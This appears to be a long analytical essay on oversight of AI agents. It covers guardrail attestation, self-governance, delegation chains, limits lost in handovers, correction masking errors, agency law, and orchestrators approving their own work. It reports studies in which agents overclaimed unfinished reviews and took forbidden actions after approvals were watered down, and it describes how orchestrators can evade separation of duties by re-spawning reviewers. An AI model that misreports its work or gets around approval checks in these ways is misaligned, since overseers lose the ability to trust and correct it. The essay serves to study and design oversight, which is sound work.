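In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system for customers who use an agent that someone else runs. The developer puts a published safety filter, the guardrail, inside a sealed area of a cloud computer, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program. The developer then loads the agent, which outsiders never see. With each answer, the hardware signs a document that contains the program's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the question and answer. A customer can compute both fingerprints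 independently and compare them with the signed document to confirm that the published filter ran on that answer.

The researchers altered the filter's code ten times and the signed document and the answer a hundred times each, and verification detected every change. The sealed area slowed the work by about a third on average and needed a machine that cost some 18 times as much per hour as a basic one. The customer must still trust the cloud provider's hardware and judge whether the filter is effective. One filter in the experiment caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and a malicious developer may find ways to defeat a public filter. Jin, Duan and colleagues therefore warn against presenting proof that the filter ran as proof of safety.

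By Sawaf's own definition, though, this check has the legitimacy he asks for, because outsiders can verify what it did, even though the judgement took place on the developer's rented machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also separates operation from inspection when it discusses the rules and software through which an organisation directs its agents. Regulators, auditors and affected people do not operate these systems but can inspect their records. That access turns what would otherwise be only an internal control into accountability. The third premise therefore supports a right of inspection, but Sawaf needs a further argument to show that every decision should be moved out of the company.

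### The case for building oversight in

People who want a system to oversee itself usually start with the need for speed. *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a post by the engineer Rahul Chandel on the *Communications of the ACM* blog, describes a platform that sent two million confirmations and regulatory notices a second across 47 markets. Each new algorithm required weeks of legal review, and compliance requirements in Europe once halted the whole operation for several weeks. Chandel proposes "autonomic governance", in which the system enforces policy on itself, adjusts its controls as risks change and corrects violations before they spread. He reports that such systems have processed billions in value more reliably than manual review, but gives no figures that would allow a comparison.

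A reader objected that governance requires a separation of powers, and compared the proposal to letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. The reply under the post narrows the claim considerably. People outside the system would define the rules and AI would execute them, only routine compliance decisions would be automatic, and the system would hand anything serious to a person. The original proposal is less clear about who sets the rules, because a system that adjusts its own controls may end up changing how much risk the company accepts.

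Speed is a reason to automate a check, but an automated check can run outside the agent. Sawaf also wants his layer to work at machine speed. Access to context is a better reason to keep the check close. Mavračić, in *Governing AI that actually listens*, an opinion piece for an association of privacy professionals, imagines a medical device that decides at two in the morning whether to give a patient insulin. A layer of rules that travels with the device could weigh the quality of the sensor reading and the system's confidence, withhold a risky dose and alert a clinician. A distant reviewer might lack those readings or receive them too late. But the layer could still be a small program separate from the model that proposes the dose. Mavračić places the decision "inside the deployed agent", which could mean the device or the model.

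*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) makes the check part of the model's own reasoning. It draws on psychological research suggesting that people follow rules more reliably when they have absorbed the reasons for them than when someone enforces them. Before any consequential action, the agent states what it intends to do, retrieves the rules that apply, reasons in writing about whether they permit the action, and then proceeds, revises its plan or passes the decision to a person. The rules come in four layers: rules for all agents, for one workflow, for one agent, and for temporary circumstances such as a supply disruption. If layers conflict, the more general one prevails.

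Bandara and colleagues tested this on a supermarket supply chain, with four scenarios and ten differently worded runs of each. The agent decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, with an average delay of 0.65 seconds. In one scenario, the agent's order came to 45,000 dollars, and the rules required human approval above 10,000. It referred the order to a person in nine of the ten runs. The researchers report perfect precision for these referrals, which means that every referral was warranted, but precision does not count the one the agent failed to make. A line of code comparing the amount with the limit would have stopped the order in all ten runs.

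Reasoning did better when the agent had to find an alternative. When a misleading request steered it towards an unregistered supplier, it switched to a registered one in nine of ten runs. A simple gate would have refused the request and left the task undone. The researchers take this as evidence that the agent can apply a rule's purpose to cases the rule's author did not foresee, but the rule already banned all unregistered suppliers. They also conclude that reasoning inside the agent is more robust than external enforcement, but they did not test the two side by side.

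Their design is less internal than the title suggests, because the rules and the log are on a separate server and another component inserts the rules into the agent's instructions. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that the same question can produce different decisions on different runs, that hostile text might cause the agent to break the rules, and that applications needing certainty should add a fixed enforcement layer.

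OpenAI describes alignment, roughly the training of a model to behave as people intend, as its "primary lever" against misbehaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer. This is reasonable, because alignment reduces the number of errors that reach the reviewer. If better training cut the invoice agent's errors from 20 to 10 in 1,000 and the reviewer still missed 60 percent of them, 6 bad payments would pass instead of 12. The gain would be smaller if the remaining errors were the ones the reviewer is most likely to miss.

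To find out whether the agent's errors have fallen, the company still needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour from GPT-6 Astra as from its predecessor. But Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, so where a monitor relies on it, the drop in flags may be partly because there is less to read. OpenAI added monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power, rather than treating alignment as a substitute for monitoring.

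### Recognising risk inside, setting limits outside

An agent is often the first to have evidence that something is wrong, but it may also be the source of the problem. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) builds a theory of governed agents around both facts. In this theory, the agent monitors its own condition, including its uncertainty, failing tools, damaged memory and unusual requests from other agents. When these signals look serious, it should gather more evidence, narrow what it is doing, ask, wait or stop. Permission boundaries and approval gates outside the agent determine what it may do, regardless of what it concludes about itself.

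Ferreira places two fixed checkpoints outside the parts of the system that learn. One controls what information the agent receives, and the other controls which actions take effect. The agent may learn and adapt, but not through any channel that could revise the constraints on its learning. Ferreira also writes that the agent "must not be its own kill-switch" and requires every deployment to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

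With the invoice agent, the inside part might detect that a supplier's bank details changed yesterday and that the delivery system is not responding, and hold a payment of 4,000 euros that no rule forbids. The outside part would refuse a payment of 12,000 euros without approval, even if the agent was confident in it. Both parts are useful because a fixed gate can't respond to yesterday's change unless someone wrote a rule about it, and an agent's caution may fail in just the conditions that call for it. Ferreira also wants the system to record decisions to wait or not act, so that an overseer could distinguish a payment the agent held back from one it overlooked.

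An error still gets past both parts if the agent doesn't notice it and the rules permit the action, as with the mistaken invoice for 9,000 euros. Catching such an error requires a reviewer who has separate information and judges the action as well as enforcing the rules. Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no results, so it is unknown how often such errors occur.

The theory also agrees with Sawaf only in part, because the two use "outside" differently. Ferreira's checkpoints are outside the learned model, but the company that owns the agent could run them and hold the shutdown power. Sawaf would call that arrangement reflexive. Ferreira's boundary may be enough to protect against a faulty agent. It protects much less against a company that would rather not know what its agent is doing, and that case requires some form of public or independent inspection.

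### Who oversees the overseer

Moving judgement outside the system raises a further problem, because an outside evaluator has blind spots of its own. Mahran points out that certifying its limits would take a sharper evaluator, which would need certifying in turn. This is true whether the evaluators are people or language models. Sawaf's proposal has the same problem, since he describes the outside layer as a layer of intelligence. He wants its decisions to be open to inspection, but the problem then applies to the inspectors.

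One way to end the chain of overseers is to make the last component so simple that people can establish its correctness without relying on another judge. This was Anderson's reason for wanting a small reference monitor. The approach works well where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, an untrusted program can search for a mathematical proof, and a small checker can go through the steps. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) applies the idea to solvers, which are programs that answer difficult logical questions. AI agents build the checkers, and the checkers are formally verified. The solver is then no longer part of the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

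The trusted base can be made smaller, but it can't be eliminated. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* observes that some systems said to rely on the small core of the proof checker Lean also rely partly on Lean's compiler, a much larger program. *Right to History* (2026) describes a small kernel for AI agents that contains an event log, a boundary checker and a few other parts. The paper treats the agents, their tools and the network as untrusted, but assumes that the kernel's code is correct and that the hardware works. It leaves machine-checked verification of the kernel to future work.

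Even a perfect proof shows only that a component meets its specification. A proof can establish that a program blocks every payment above 10,000 euros, but not that 10,000 euros is the right limit or that the company should make a given purchase.

Where judgement is unavoidable, overseers can check one another, so that no overseer has to sit above all the others. This helps only if their blind spots differ. According to Mahran, a new monitor adds to what a group can distinguish if and only if it separates some pair of inputs that every existing member confuses. Suppose four invoices cover every combination of genuine or altered bank details and delivered or undelivered goods. A reviewer who checks only bank details sorts them into two groups, as does one who checks only deliveries, and together they can tell all four apart. A third reviewer who also checks only bank details adds nothing to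 what the group can distinguish, though she may still catch a mistake by the first.

Mutual checking also lets overseers learn of blind spots they could never report themselves. It cannot reveal a blind spot they all share, and reviewers built on similar models may share many. It also depends on their willingness to report one another. *Self-governing systems* warns that a few members of any organisation tend to end up running it for their own benefit, which is one reason the paper's rules include appeals and limits on what the group may change.

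The remaining way to end the regress is to give a person or public body final authority. This settles who is entitled to decide, which neither a proof nor a ring of reviewers can do. It also gives anyone harmed by a payment somebody to hold responsible, but it does not make the decision correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on decades of automation research to argue that having a human overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she had no realistic means of preventing. The invoice company's finance director would be in that position if the company named her the final authority but showed her only the agent's summaries.

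## Delegated reasoning and the chain of responsibility

The finance director's position gets worse when the invoice agent delegates work to other agents. She is then responsible for payments whose justification has passed through several agents, each of which may have received only what the previous one wrote. How much this weakens oversight depends on what the invoice agent hands over.

### Task, judgement and check

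The invoice agent can delegate a task, such as reading the total and bank details off a scanned invoice. The result is a few facts that anyone can check against the scan. The agent still decides whether to pay, and the reviewer still approves payments above 10,000 euros.

An agent can also delegate a judgement. Suppose a supplier has raised its prices by 12 percent, and the invoice agent asks a sub-agent whether the contract allows this. If the sub-agent answers yes, the invoice agent acts on a conclusion it did not reach, and a reviewer who doubts the answer has to read the contract and redo the reasoning.

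The reviewer may then delegate the check on that judgement. With fifty large payments waiting, she asks the invoice agent to have a second sub-agent confirm the reading of the contract. The report comes back as "confirmed", and she approves the payment. A separate person still gives the approval, but the checker is part of the acting system, because the invoice agent chose it, wrote its instructions and selected its documents. That system now does both the seeing and the judging. The reviewer can still stop a payment, but she has no independent reason to do so.

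She could have avoided this result by delegating the check to, for example, a contracts clerk who opens the contract himself. The result depends mainly on who appoints and briefs the checker.

Some designers keep judgement in a single agent. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a design for research agents, the main agent sends sub-agents to gather information but decides for itself whether their findings fit together. The sub-agents cannot delegate further. But the main agent sees only their reports, and if a report cites no sources, it cannot tell a well-supported conclusion from an invented one.

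A report that a check took place has the same weakness. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had agents review large collections of files and looked at what they claimed when they had not finished. Two of Anthropic's models explicitly overclaimed in 24 of 43 incomplete reviews that used sub-agents and in 63 of 85 that did not. The agents chose whether to delegate, so the comparison does not show that delegation makes reports more honest. Both rates are far too high to treat the word "confirmed" as proof that any agent read the contract.

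### The DeepMind framework

The most detailed proposal for managing such chains is *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026). They treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work. Much of the paper concerns future markets in which agents bid for tasks, but its main steps also apply to a single company.

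The first step, which the paper calls "contract-first decomposition", is to split the work until someone can verify each part. An agent may hand over a piece of work only if there is a precise way to check the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent divides the piece again. "Should we pay this invoice?" might become three questions: whether the goods arrived, whether the bank details match the register, and whether the price matches the contract. The first two are simple lookups, but the third may require judgment. If the contract permits "reasonable" increases, a program couldn't check the price even after further division, so the framework would assign that question to a person. Verifying every part also doesn't show that the work was divided correctly. The payment could still be wrong after three correct answers if nobody asked whether the company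 ordered the goods.

Before work starts, the parties agree on roles, resource limits, progress reports and how much the delegate may decide. The agreement can allow the delegate to find and instruct further delegates, which the researchers describe as "delegating the act of delegation itself".

The next step is for the delegating agent to give the sub-agent only the permissions its part of the task requires. The sub-agent that reads the contract would get read access to one supplier's folder and no access to the payment system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest doing this with tokens, digital credentials that carry their own restrictions. Each agent in the chain can add more restrictions before passing a token on. They also point out that an agent may be good at a task but bad at judging whom to trust with it, so an outside verifier may need to approve the transfer.

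Restricting sub-agents' permissions is the most dependable part of the framework because it doesn't rely on anyone's report. A sub-agent without access to the payment system can't make a payment, whatever it concludes. It can still influence what other agents do, however. If it misreads the contract, it can cause the invoice agent, which does have access, to pay the wrong amount.

Monitoring is harder when agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, because A may have no agreement with C and B may not want to reveal its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues propose that A delegate the monitoring of C to B, which would sign a report on C's performance and send it to A. A would then monitor how well B monitors, and a trusted third party would certify B's methods. The certificate is the only evidence from outside the chain, and it covers B's general procedure, not what B did this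 time. The signature proves that B issued the report but not that B checked C's work carefully, and B has a reason to rate C generously because B is responsible for C's work.

Responsibility passes back up the same chain. If C's mistake costs A money, A holds B liable, and B can't escape liability by blaming C but can seek compensation from it. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a person at the top of a long chain cannot audit distant delegates, and that this may leave an "accountability vacuum". They propose a liability firebreak, a point fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. They also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

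The paper reports no test of this design, and it describes current practice as far from it. Under A2A, a widely used protocol for communication between agents, a delegator would accept a task marked complete without verifying it further.

Tomasev and Yadav (2026) later gave more modest, practical advice in *How agents can delegate better*, written in August for Google Cloud's business customers. They recommend breaking work into parts that someone can reliably verify, using cheaper models for simple tasks, and giving each sub-agent the minimum permissions. They concede that some parts will always need subjective assessment, and they say that finding those parts is a good way to decide where to spend human time. They do not mention liability or firebreaks.

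Tomasev and Yadav's last recommendation is that agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person. It addresses what the American executive Chester Barnard called in 1938 the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions an employee carries out without question. Agents have a wide zone because they generally comply with anything their safety training or instructions don't rule out, so a slightly wrong instruction can pass through many agents in a chain before one questions it. The recommendation helps when the ambiguity is visible, but an agent can't ask about a condition that an earlier agent left out.

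### How limits get lost

Permissions protect only the limits that someone has turned into permissions. Many others travel as text, such as "don't pay this supplier until we settle the dispute about March". If each handover preserves such a limit with probability p, the probability that it survives n handovers is

P(limit survives) = pⁿ

If a limit has a probability p = 0.98 of surviving each handover, it survives five handovers with probability 0.90 and ten with probability 0.82. With ten such limits, the chance that all survive five handovers is only about 36 percent.

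The formula assumes that every handover is equally risky, that losses are independent, that a limit is either intact or gone, and that nothing restores a lost limit. Independence is the most doubtful assumption when the same model writes all the summaries. Suppose 2 percent of limits are worded in a way that makes the model always drop them, and it never drops the others. Then 98 percent of limits would survive a chain of any length, but the company would lose the same ones every time.

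Checking changes the result, and the effect depends on what the checker compares. In the table, each check is assumed to have an independent 90% chance of detecting and restoring a missing limit.

| Arrangement | Survives 5 handovers | Survives 10 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| Compare each message with the previous one | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Compare only the last message with the original | 99.0% | 98.2% |
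| Compare every message with the original | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Comparing the final message with the original request once works as well as making ten comparisons between neighbouring messages, because comparing neighbours can't recover a limit that an earlier check missed. Comparing every message with the original stops losses from accumulating. A check at the end comes too late if an agent halfway along has already acted. A checker that misses a limit once may also miss it again, which would make the last row too optimistic.

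Actual loss rates vary widely between models. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents customer checks of the kind banks must perform, and counted how often a relevant fact found by one agent failed to reach the agent making the decision. Over two handovers, the open model Qwen2.5-32B lost 9 of 16 facts in a fixed pipeline and 22 of 26 when an orchestrator directed sub-agents. The stronger gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 in the pipeline and 1 of 18 with the orchestrator. Its pipeline result implies that roughly 0.98 of facts survived each handover, although one lost fact is very little to base a rate on. A single agent lost nothing, since it had no handovers. Both models are well behind the best current ones and handled only 8 of 596 cases fully correctly, so the rates may not carry over to better systems.

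The deciding agent let a suspicious case through when a summary omitted a sign of risk, and escalated a harmless case when the summary omitted a fact that cleared the customer. In both cases, one agent lost the information and another broke the rule, so a log that shows only who made the final decision would point to the wrong agent.

Summaries also lose restrictions more easily than the facts they apply to. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, scored how well restrictions such as "for the scheduler only" survived in summaries, with 1 meaning fully intact. Restrictions scored about 0.80 in ordinary summaries and about 0.57 in summaries of at most 25 words, while the facts survived almost completely. The next agent receives a summary that looks complete, with no sign that a restriction existed. Replacing the prose with a correct list of permitted recipients nearly ended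 improper disclosure, but with an incorrect list, disclosure was as high as with no restriction.

A limit can stop working even when it stays in the text. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent correctly found that a required approval was missing. The handover still mentioned the approval but might describe it as a formality, and the next agent went ahead. When the handover left the approval for a later agent to sort out, 77 percent of the blocks lost their force and 61 percent of runs ended in a forbidden action. The researchers had told the acting agent not to let mere caveats stop it, which probably raised the 61 percent figure.

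They then tried two repairs on a set of damaged handovers that had led to forbidden actions 85 percent of the time. Restoring the full description of the block reduced that rate to zero. Telling the acting agent to check its authorisation reduced it to 1.6 percent, but 95 percent of the handovers were still damaged, so anyone else who relied on those records later would be working from faulty information.

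Asking agents to be careful is not enough. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes an agent that was told to copy its instructions word for word, yet lost or badly degraded them after several delegations. Ordinary software can carry the original text instead and check the final decision against it. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues had the first agent turn a user's request into a list of precise requirements. Program code then signed the list and compared the final decision with it. With the small model Qwen3-8B and no attacker, the share of decisions that broke a requirement fell from 56 to 15 percent. The share of fully correct decisions stayed at 44 percent, so the improvement came from refusing to act.

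When the researchers supplied a correct list, no violating decision got through, so the remaining errors arose when the first agent wrote the list, before the code signed it. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, broke requirements somewhat more often with the signed list than with an ordinary structured message (11 percent versus 3 percent), though the study did not test whether the difference was more than chance. The signature guarantees only that nobody altered the list on the way, and the signed reports in the DeepMind framework offer the same guarantee. If the first agent misunderstands the dispute about March, the signature will still be valid and every later agent will receive the misunderstanding.

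### What corrected results hide

The acting agent that behaved well despite a damaged handover is an example of a wider problem that Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls masking. When someone corrects a delegate's mistakes, the results look good, which makes it harder to tell how far to trust the delegate.

In his model, a delegate's outputs are either right or wrong, and a corrector catches and fixes a fixed share of the wrong ones. Let raw be the share that is right before correction and c the share of errors the corrector catches. Then

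corrected = raw + (1 − raw) × c

and the masking index is

M* = corrected / raw

In Azevedo's example, raw is 0.667 and c is 0.70. The corrected share is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90, and M* is 1.35. Someone who sees only the corrected results would think the delegate is 35 percent better than its own record shows.

The size of that effect depends partly on his assumptions. The delegate in the example is right 80 percent of the time, but its record shows 0.667 only because the model discounts old evidence towards zero. With 0.80 in the formula, the corrected share is 0.94 and M* is about 1.18, so the masking is smaller but still present.

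The invoice company could be misled in the same way. Its agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 invoices and its reviewer misses 60 percent of them, so 12 bad payments pass. Suppose an update doubles the agent's errors to 40, but a more careful reviewer starts at the same time and misses only 30 percent, so 12 bad payments still pass. A company that counts only bad payments sees a stable record and might let the agent pay up to 20,000 euros without review. On payments no longer reviewed, the error rate would be 4 percent, not the 1.2 percent in the company's reports. The masking index would rise only from 1.01 to 1.03, a change that is easy to miss. For an agent that is usually right, the number of errors before and after review is more informative than the ratio.

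Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction wherever one party delegates to another, and basing the delegate's authority on the uncorrected results. In his simulations, a policy that relied on corrected results granted 36 percent too much authority. He also found that masking builds up along a chain of delegation because each delegate starts from work that someone has already corrected, so he advises improving the earliest stages first.

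The number of errors before correction is hard to measure. A log of the reviewer's corrections would show 8 errors before the update and 28 after it, but the increase could mean that the agent got worse, the reviewer got better, or both. To find the true figure of 40, the company must have someone work out the right answer for a sample of invoices, including ones the reviewer passed. Azevedo suggests using a separate sample of unreviewed work for this.

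Masking is a particular problem for the DeepMind framework, where agents earn a reputation from completed tasks and a good reputation brings lighter monitoring. If B quietly repairs C's work and certifies the task as complete, C gets credit for B's repairs and less supervision next time. Tomašev and colleagues also propose scoring how an agent works as well as what it delivers, which would help if the score accounted for the repairs.

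The formula is simple arithmetic and holds whenever its definitions apply. The strength of masking in real companies is unknown because Azevedo's tests were all simulations, except for one partly reconstructed software project. His delegates also don't adapt to the corrector, and his corrector never tires or becomes more lenient.

### Sub-agents in the law of agency

People passed work down chains long before software did, and the law has rules for it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, covers subagents in section 3.15. Suppose the company hires a bookkeeping firm to pay its invoices, and the firm hires a freelancer as a subagent to do some of the work. The firm may appoint her only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so, and it is responsible to the company for her conduct.

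Under section 3.15, the freelancer is also an agent of the company. She owes it loyalty, must stay within her authority and must follow its lawful instructions. The company therefore has two parties that answer to it, including the freelancer who did the work. In the DeepMind framework, by contrast, A has no direct relationship with C and can turn only to B.

If software takes the place of the firm or the freelancer, section 3.15 no longer fits. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both agree to it, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to be under anyone's control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents at common law, though some scholars disagree. Treating agency as a matter of degree could reconcile the two views, with a stronger case for applying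 agency law as systems become more autonomous. But the same article cites legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that agency stops being useful just where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

The rule's requirement of authority to appoint still carries over well, because the company can decide whether its invoice agent may create sub-agents, and the harness can enforce that decision. The duties carry over only as instructions, since an agent that breaks them has no money to pay damages and no livelihood to lose. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that delegates deposit a bond to compensate the injured party, but the money would come from whoever deployed the agent.

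Responsibility for the subagent's conduct does not carry over to AI agents. If the invoice agent and its sub-agents all run on the company's own account, the company bears the loss from their mistakes because there is no intermediary to hold liable. That is consistent with one purpose of agency law, which Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* describes as ensuring that principals don't escape liability by acting through agents. But the company loses a middle party with its own reasons to be careful. The bookkeeping firm checks the freelancer's work because it will have to pay for her mistakes, and the invoice agent has no such reason to check a sub-agent's work.

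The company can restore that incentive by contract if another business supplies the sub-agent and accepts liability for it. The only accountable parties in a chain of ten agents are therefore the people and organisations behind it, and often there is just one. A liability firebreak has the same limitation, because liability can pass to software only if a person or company has agreed to bear it.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) suggests using agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, without applying it directly to software. For the invoice company, this could mean naming a person to answer for each agent that can appoint others. To be more than a "liability sponge", that person would need the contract itself, enough time to read it, and the power to withdraw the agent's permission to delegate.

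## Recursive orchestration and self-approval

An agent that may appoint other agents can also organise their work. Suppose the company lets its invoice agent run the month-end payments as an orchestrator. The agent divides the work into jobs, such as reading each invoice, comparing it with the order and requesting payment. It creates a sub-agent for each job, writes the instructions and chooses which documents the sub-agent sees. It then accepts each result, rejects it or orders another attempt.

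The head of an accounts department has similar powers, but her staff know things she never told them, because they remember last month's dispute and talk to the warehouse. They can also complain to her boss. A sub-agent has only its training, its instructions and whatever it can look up with its tools. The orchestrator controls most of that, so it can shape a sub-agent's conclusion without stating it.

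### Recursive language models

A simple form of recursive orchestration comes from research on long documents. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and their answers often get worse well before that limit. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) had a model work on a long text without loading all of it.

The system stores the text as a variable in a programming environment. The main model, called the root, receives only a short description of the text, such as its length and opening words, and writes code to examine the rest. That code can call a language model on any slice of the text, including in a loop that makes thousands of calls. The code stores the answers in more variables, and the root receives only a shortened version of what the code prints. The root continues until it marks an answer as final.

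A maximum depth limits the recursion. With a maximum of 0, the root model can run code but can't call other models. With a maximum of 1, it can call ordinary models, which answer and stop. With a higher maximum, it can call models that run code and make calls of their own, so they are also orchestrators.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. On a task that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, while the recursive system scored 43.9 at depth 0, 58.0 at depth 1, 65.5 at depth 2 and 76.0 at depth 3. More depth didn't always help. On questions about program code, the score reached 66.0 at depth 2 but fell to 58.0 at depth 3. When Qwen3-Coder was the model, the score on a task of labelling and counting entries fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues explain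 that this model often makes programming errors, which deeper recursion spreads to the sub-calls.

The researchers also had to warn Qwen3-Coder against making too many calls, because it otherwise made thousands for basic tasks. With GPT-5, the median recursive run cost less than the median run of the model alone, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer pushed the average cost above it. The paper calls guardrails for such systems "highly underexplored".

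The root's transcript is a poor record of such a run. It contains code and shortened printouts, but much of the reading and judging happens in calls whose answers may never appear there. Suppose the invoice agent searches 4,000 pages of contracts this way, with a loop that checks whether each page allows a price increase. If it should have checked for increases above 10 percent, all 4,000 answers will have the same mistake, and an overseer who compares them with one another will not find it.

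### Dynamic workflows

In 2026, Anthropic released a broader kind of orchestration in its programming tool Claude Code. The model can write a script, called a dynamic workflow, that creates and coordinates sub-agents for a particular task. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this as Claude writing its own harness. The script can choose which model each sub-agent uses and whether it works in a separate copy of the files. Each sub-agent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, according to Anthropic's documentation. *Ingest*, a summary of the documentation, gives a limit of 1,000 sub-agents per run, with 16 working at a time, and says Claude receives only the final answer because the script keeps the intermediate results.

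Anthropic's reasons for this design resemble the reasons for separating duties. A model that does everything in one conversation may stop after 35 of 50 items and declare the job done. It may lose track of restrictions when it summarises its work, and it tends to favour its own findings when judging them. A workflow therefore divides the work among separate sub-agents, and one common pattern adds another sub-agent to look for faults in each result.

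Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that the engineer Jarred Sumner used workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. Eleven days after the first change, Sumner had about 750,000 lines of Rust that passed 99.8 percent of the existing tests.

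According to Anthropic's documentation, all workers in Claude Code are Claude sessions. The two reviewers therefore probably shared some blind spots with each other and with the agent that wrote the file. The tests were a more independent check because they existed before the translation began, but they would lose that independence if the agents could edit them.

The script helps oversight because a person can read it before it runs. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* says that users can also rerun it. The first time a workflow starts, Claude Code shows the user what is about to run and asks for confirmation. But the user is approving a plan that may lead to thousands of steps.

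### How quickly the numbers grow

If every agent creates b sub-agents and this continues for d levels, the number of sub-agents is

b + b² + … + bᵈ

If each agent creates five sub-agents, three levels of delegation produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents. At 20 tool calls each, they make 3,100 calls. A person who spent one minute on each call would need almost 52 hours to review them all. A fourth level would raise the totals to 780 sub-agents and 15,600 calls.

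Most of these agents are several steps removed from anyone at the company. An employee instructs the orchestrator, which instructs five sub-agents. By the time the task reaches the 125 agents at the lowest level, three agents in turn have rewritten it, and each may have left out one of its limits.

Commercial systems reach similar numbers with a single layer of sub-agents. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 as an orchestrator that, according to Kimi's website, can deploy up to 100 sub-agents and make more than 1,500 tool calls.

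The number of sub-agents also depends on how developers train the orchestrator, so a large number doesn't prove that the task needed them. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes two rewards added to the one for solving the task. The first was for creating sub-agents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. But it could collect this reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, so the developers added a second reward for sub-agents that finished their assignments. They phased out both added rewards by the end of training.

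Most actions in the invoice example would be harmless lookups, and a check at the payment system can still catch every payment, however many agents contributed to it. Finding out why the agents proposed a payment takes much more work, because it can require reading several whole trajectories.

### How separation turns into self-approval

The company will want agents to approve some actions because there are thousands to check. Suppose the orchestrator creates one agent to propose payments and another to approve them. The log shows two names for each payment, as the maker-checker rule requires.

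But the orchestrator wrote both sets of instructions and chose both sets of documents. If it misreads a contract as allowing a supplier to charge 12 percent more, it will tell the paying agent to pay the new price and the reviewing agent to treat that price as correct. Both follow their instructions, and the bad payment goes out with both agents' names on it. The orchestrator has in effect approved its own mistake, although it didn't intend to get around the rule.

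Suppose 20 of 1,000 payments are bad, 12 because of a mistake by the orchestrator and 8 because of a slip by the paying agent. The reviewing agent misses 10 percent of the slips but all of the orchestrator's mistakes, because it received those mistakes as instructions. Nearly 13 bad payments get through, compared with 2 if it missed 10 percent of both kinds.

The orchestrator's power to reject results causes a further problem. If it can discard a reviewer's refusal and create a new reviewer, a payment needs only one approval out of any number of attempts. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a particular bad payment. The chance that at least one of ten reviewers approves it is

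1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

An orchestrator might keep seeking approval after a refusal in good faith, since repeating a failed step is normal in software. Anthropic describes workflows that keep iterating until the agents' answers converge, which is sensible when the agents are looking for bugs. But when an agent needs approval, a refusal should stand until someone outside the acting system lifts it.

### An arrow test

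A reviewer can check for this kind of self-approval by listing the components and drawing an arrow from one to another wherever the first creates, instructs, informs or evaluates the second. If a path of arrows leads to the approver from the proposer, or from an agent that directs the proposer, the approval is not fully separate. This test is an illustration and does not come from the literature.

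The table applies the test to two versions of the invoice example. In both, the orchestrator directs the paying agent.

| Arrow to the reviewer | Version 1: orchestrator appoints the reviewer | Version 2: finance department appoints the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Creates it | Orchestrator | Finance department |
| Instructs it | Orchestrator | Finance department |
| Informs it | Orchestrator and paying agent | Paying agent's request, original invoice, order system and warehouse records |
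| Evaluates its verdict | Orchestrator | Finance director |

Version 1 fails because the orchestrator directs the proposer and has every kind of arrow to the reviewer. Renaming the reviewer or giving it a fresh conversation would not remove any of these arrows.

Version 2 is much better, but one arrow from the paying agent remains because a reviewer has to know what it is approving. The risk this creates depends on what the request contains. A payee, an amount and an invoice number give the reviewer something to check against its own records. Three paragraphs on why the price is correct could persuade an AI reviewer, so the company should restrict the request to fixed fields.

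The orchestrator's indirect influence over the reviewer is easy to overlook. If another of the orchestrator's sub-agents updates the order system, the orchestrator can influence the records that the reviewer relies on. The company can prevent this by removing the sub-agent's permission to edit orders. The orchestrator has a weaker influence if the finance department adjusts the reviewer each month after reading the orchestrator's report on false alarms. Someone in the department could look at a sample of the refusals instead of relying on that report.

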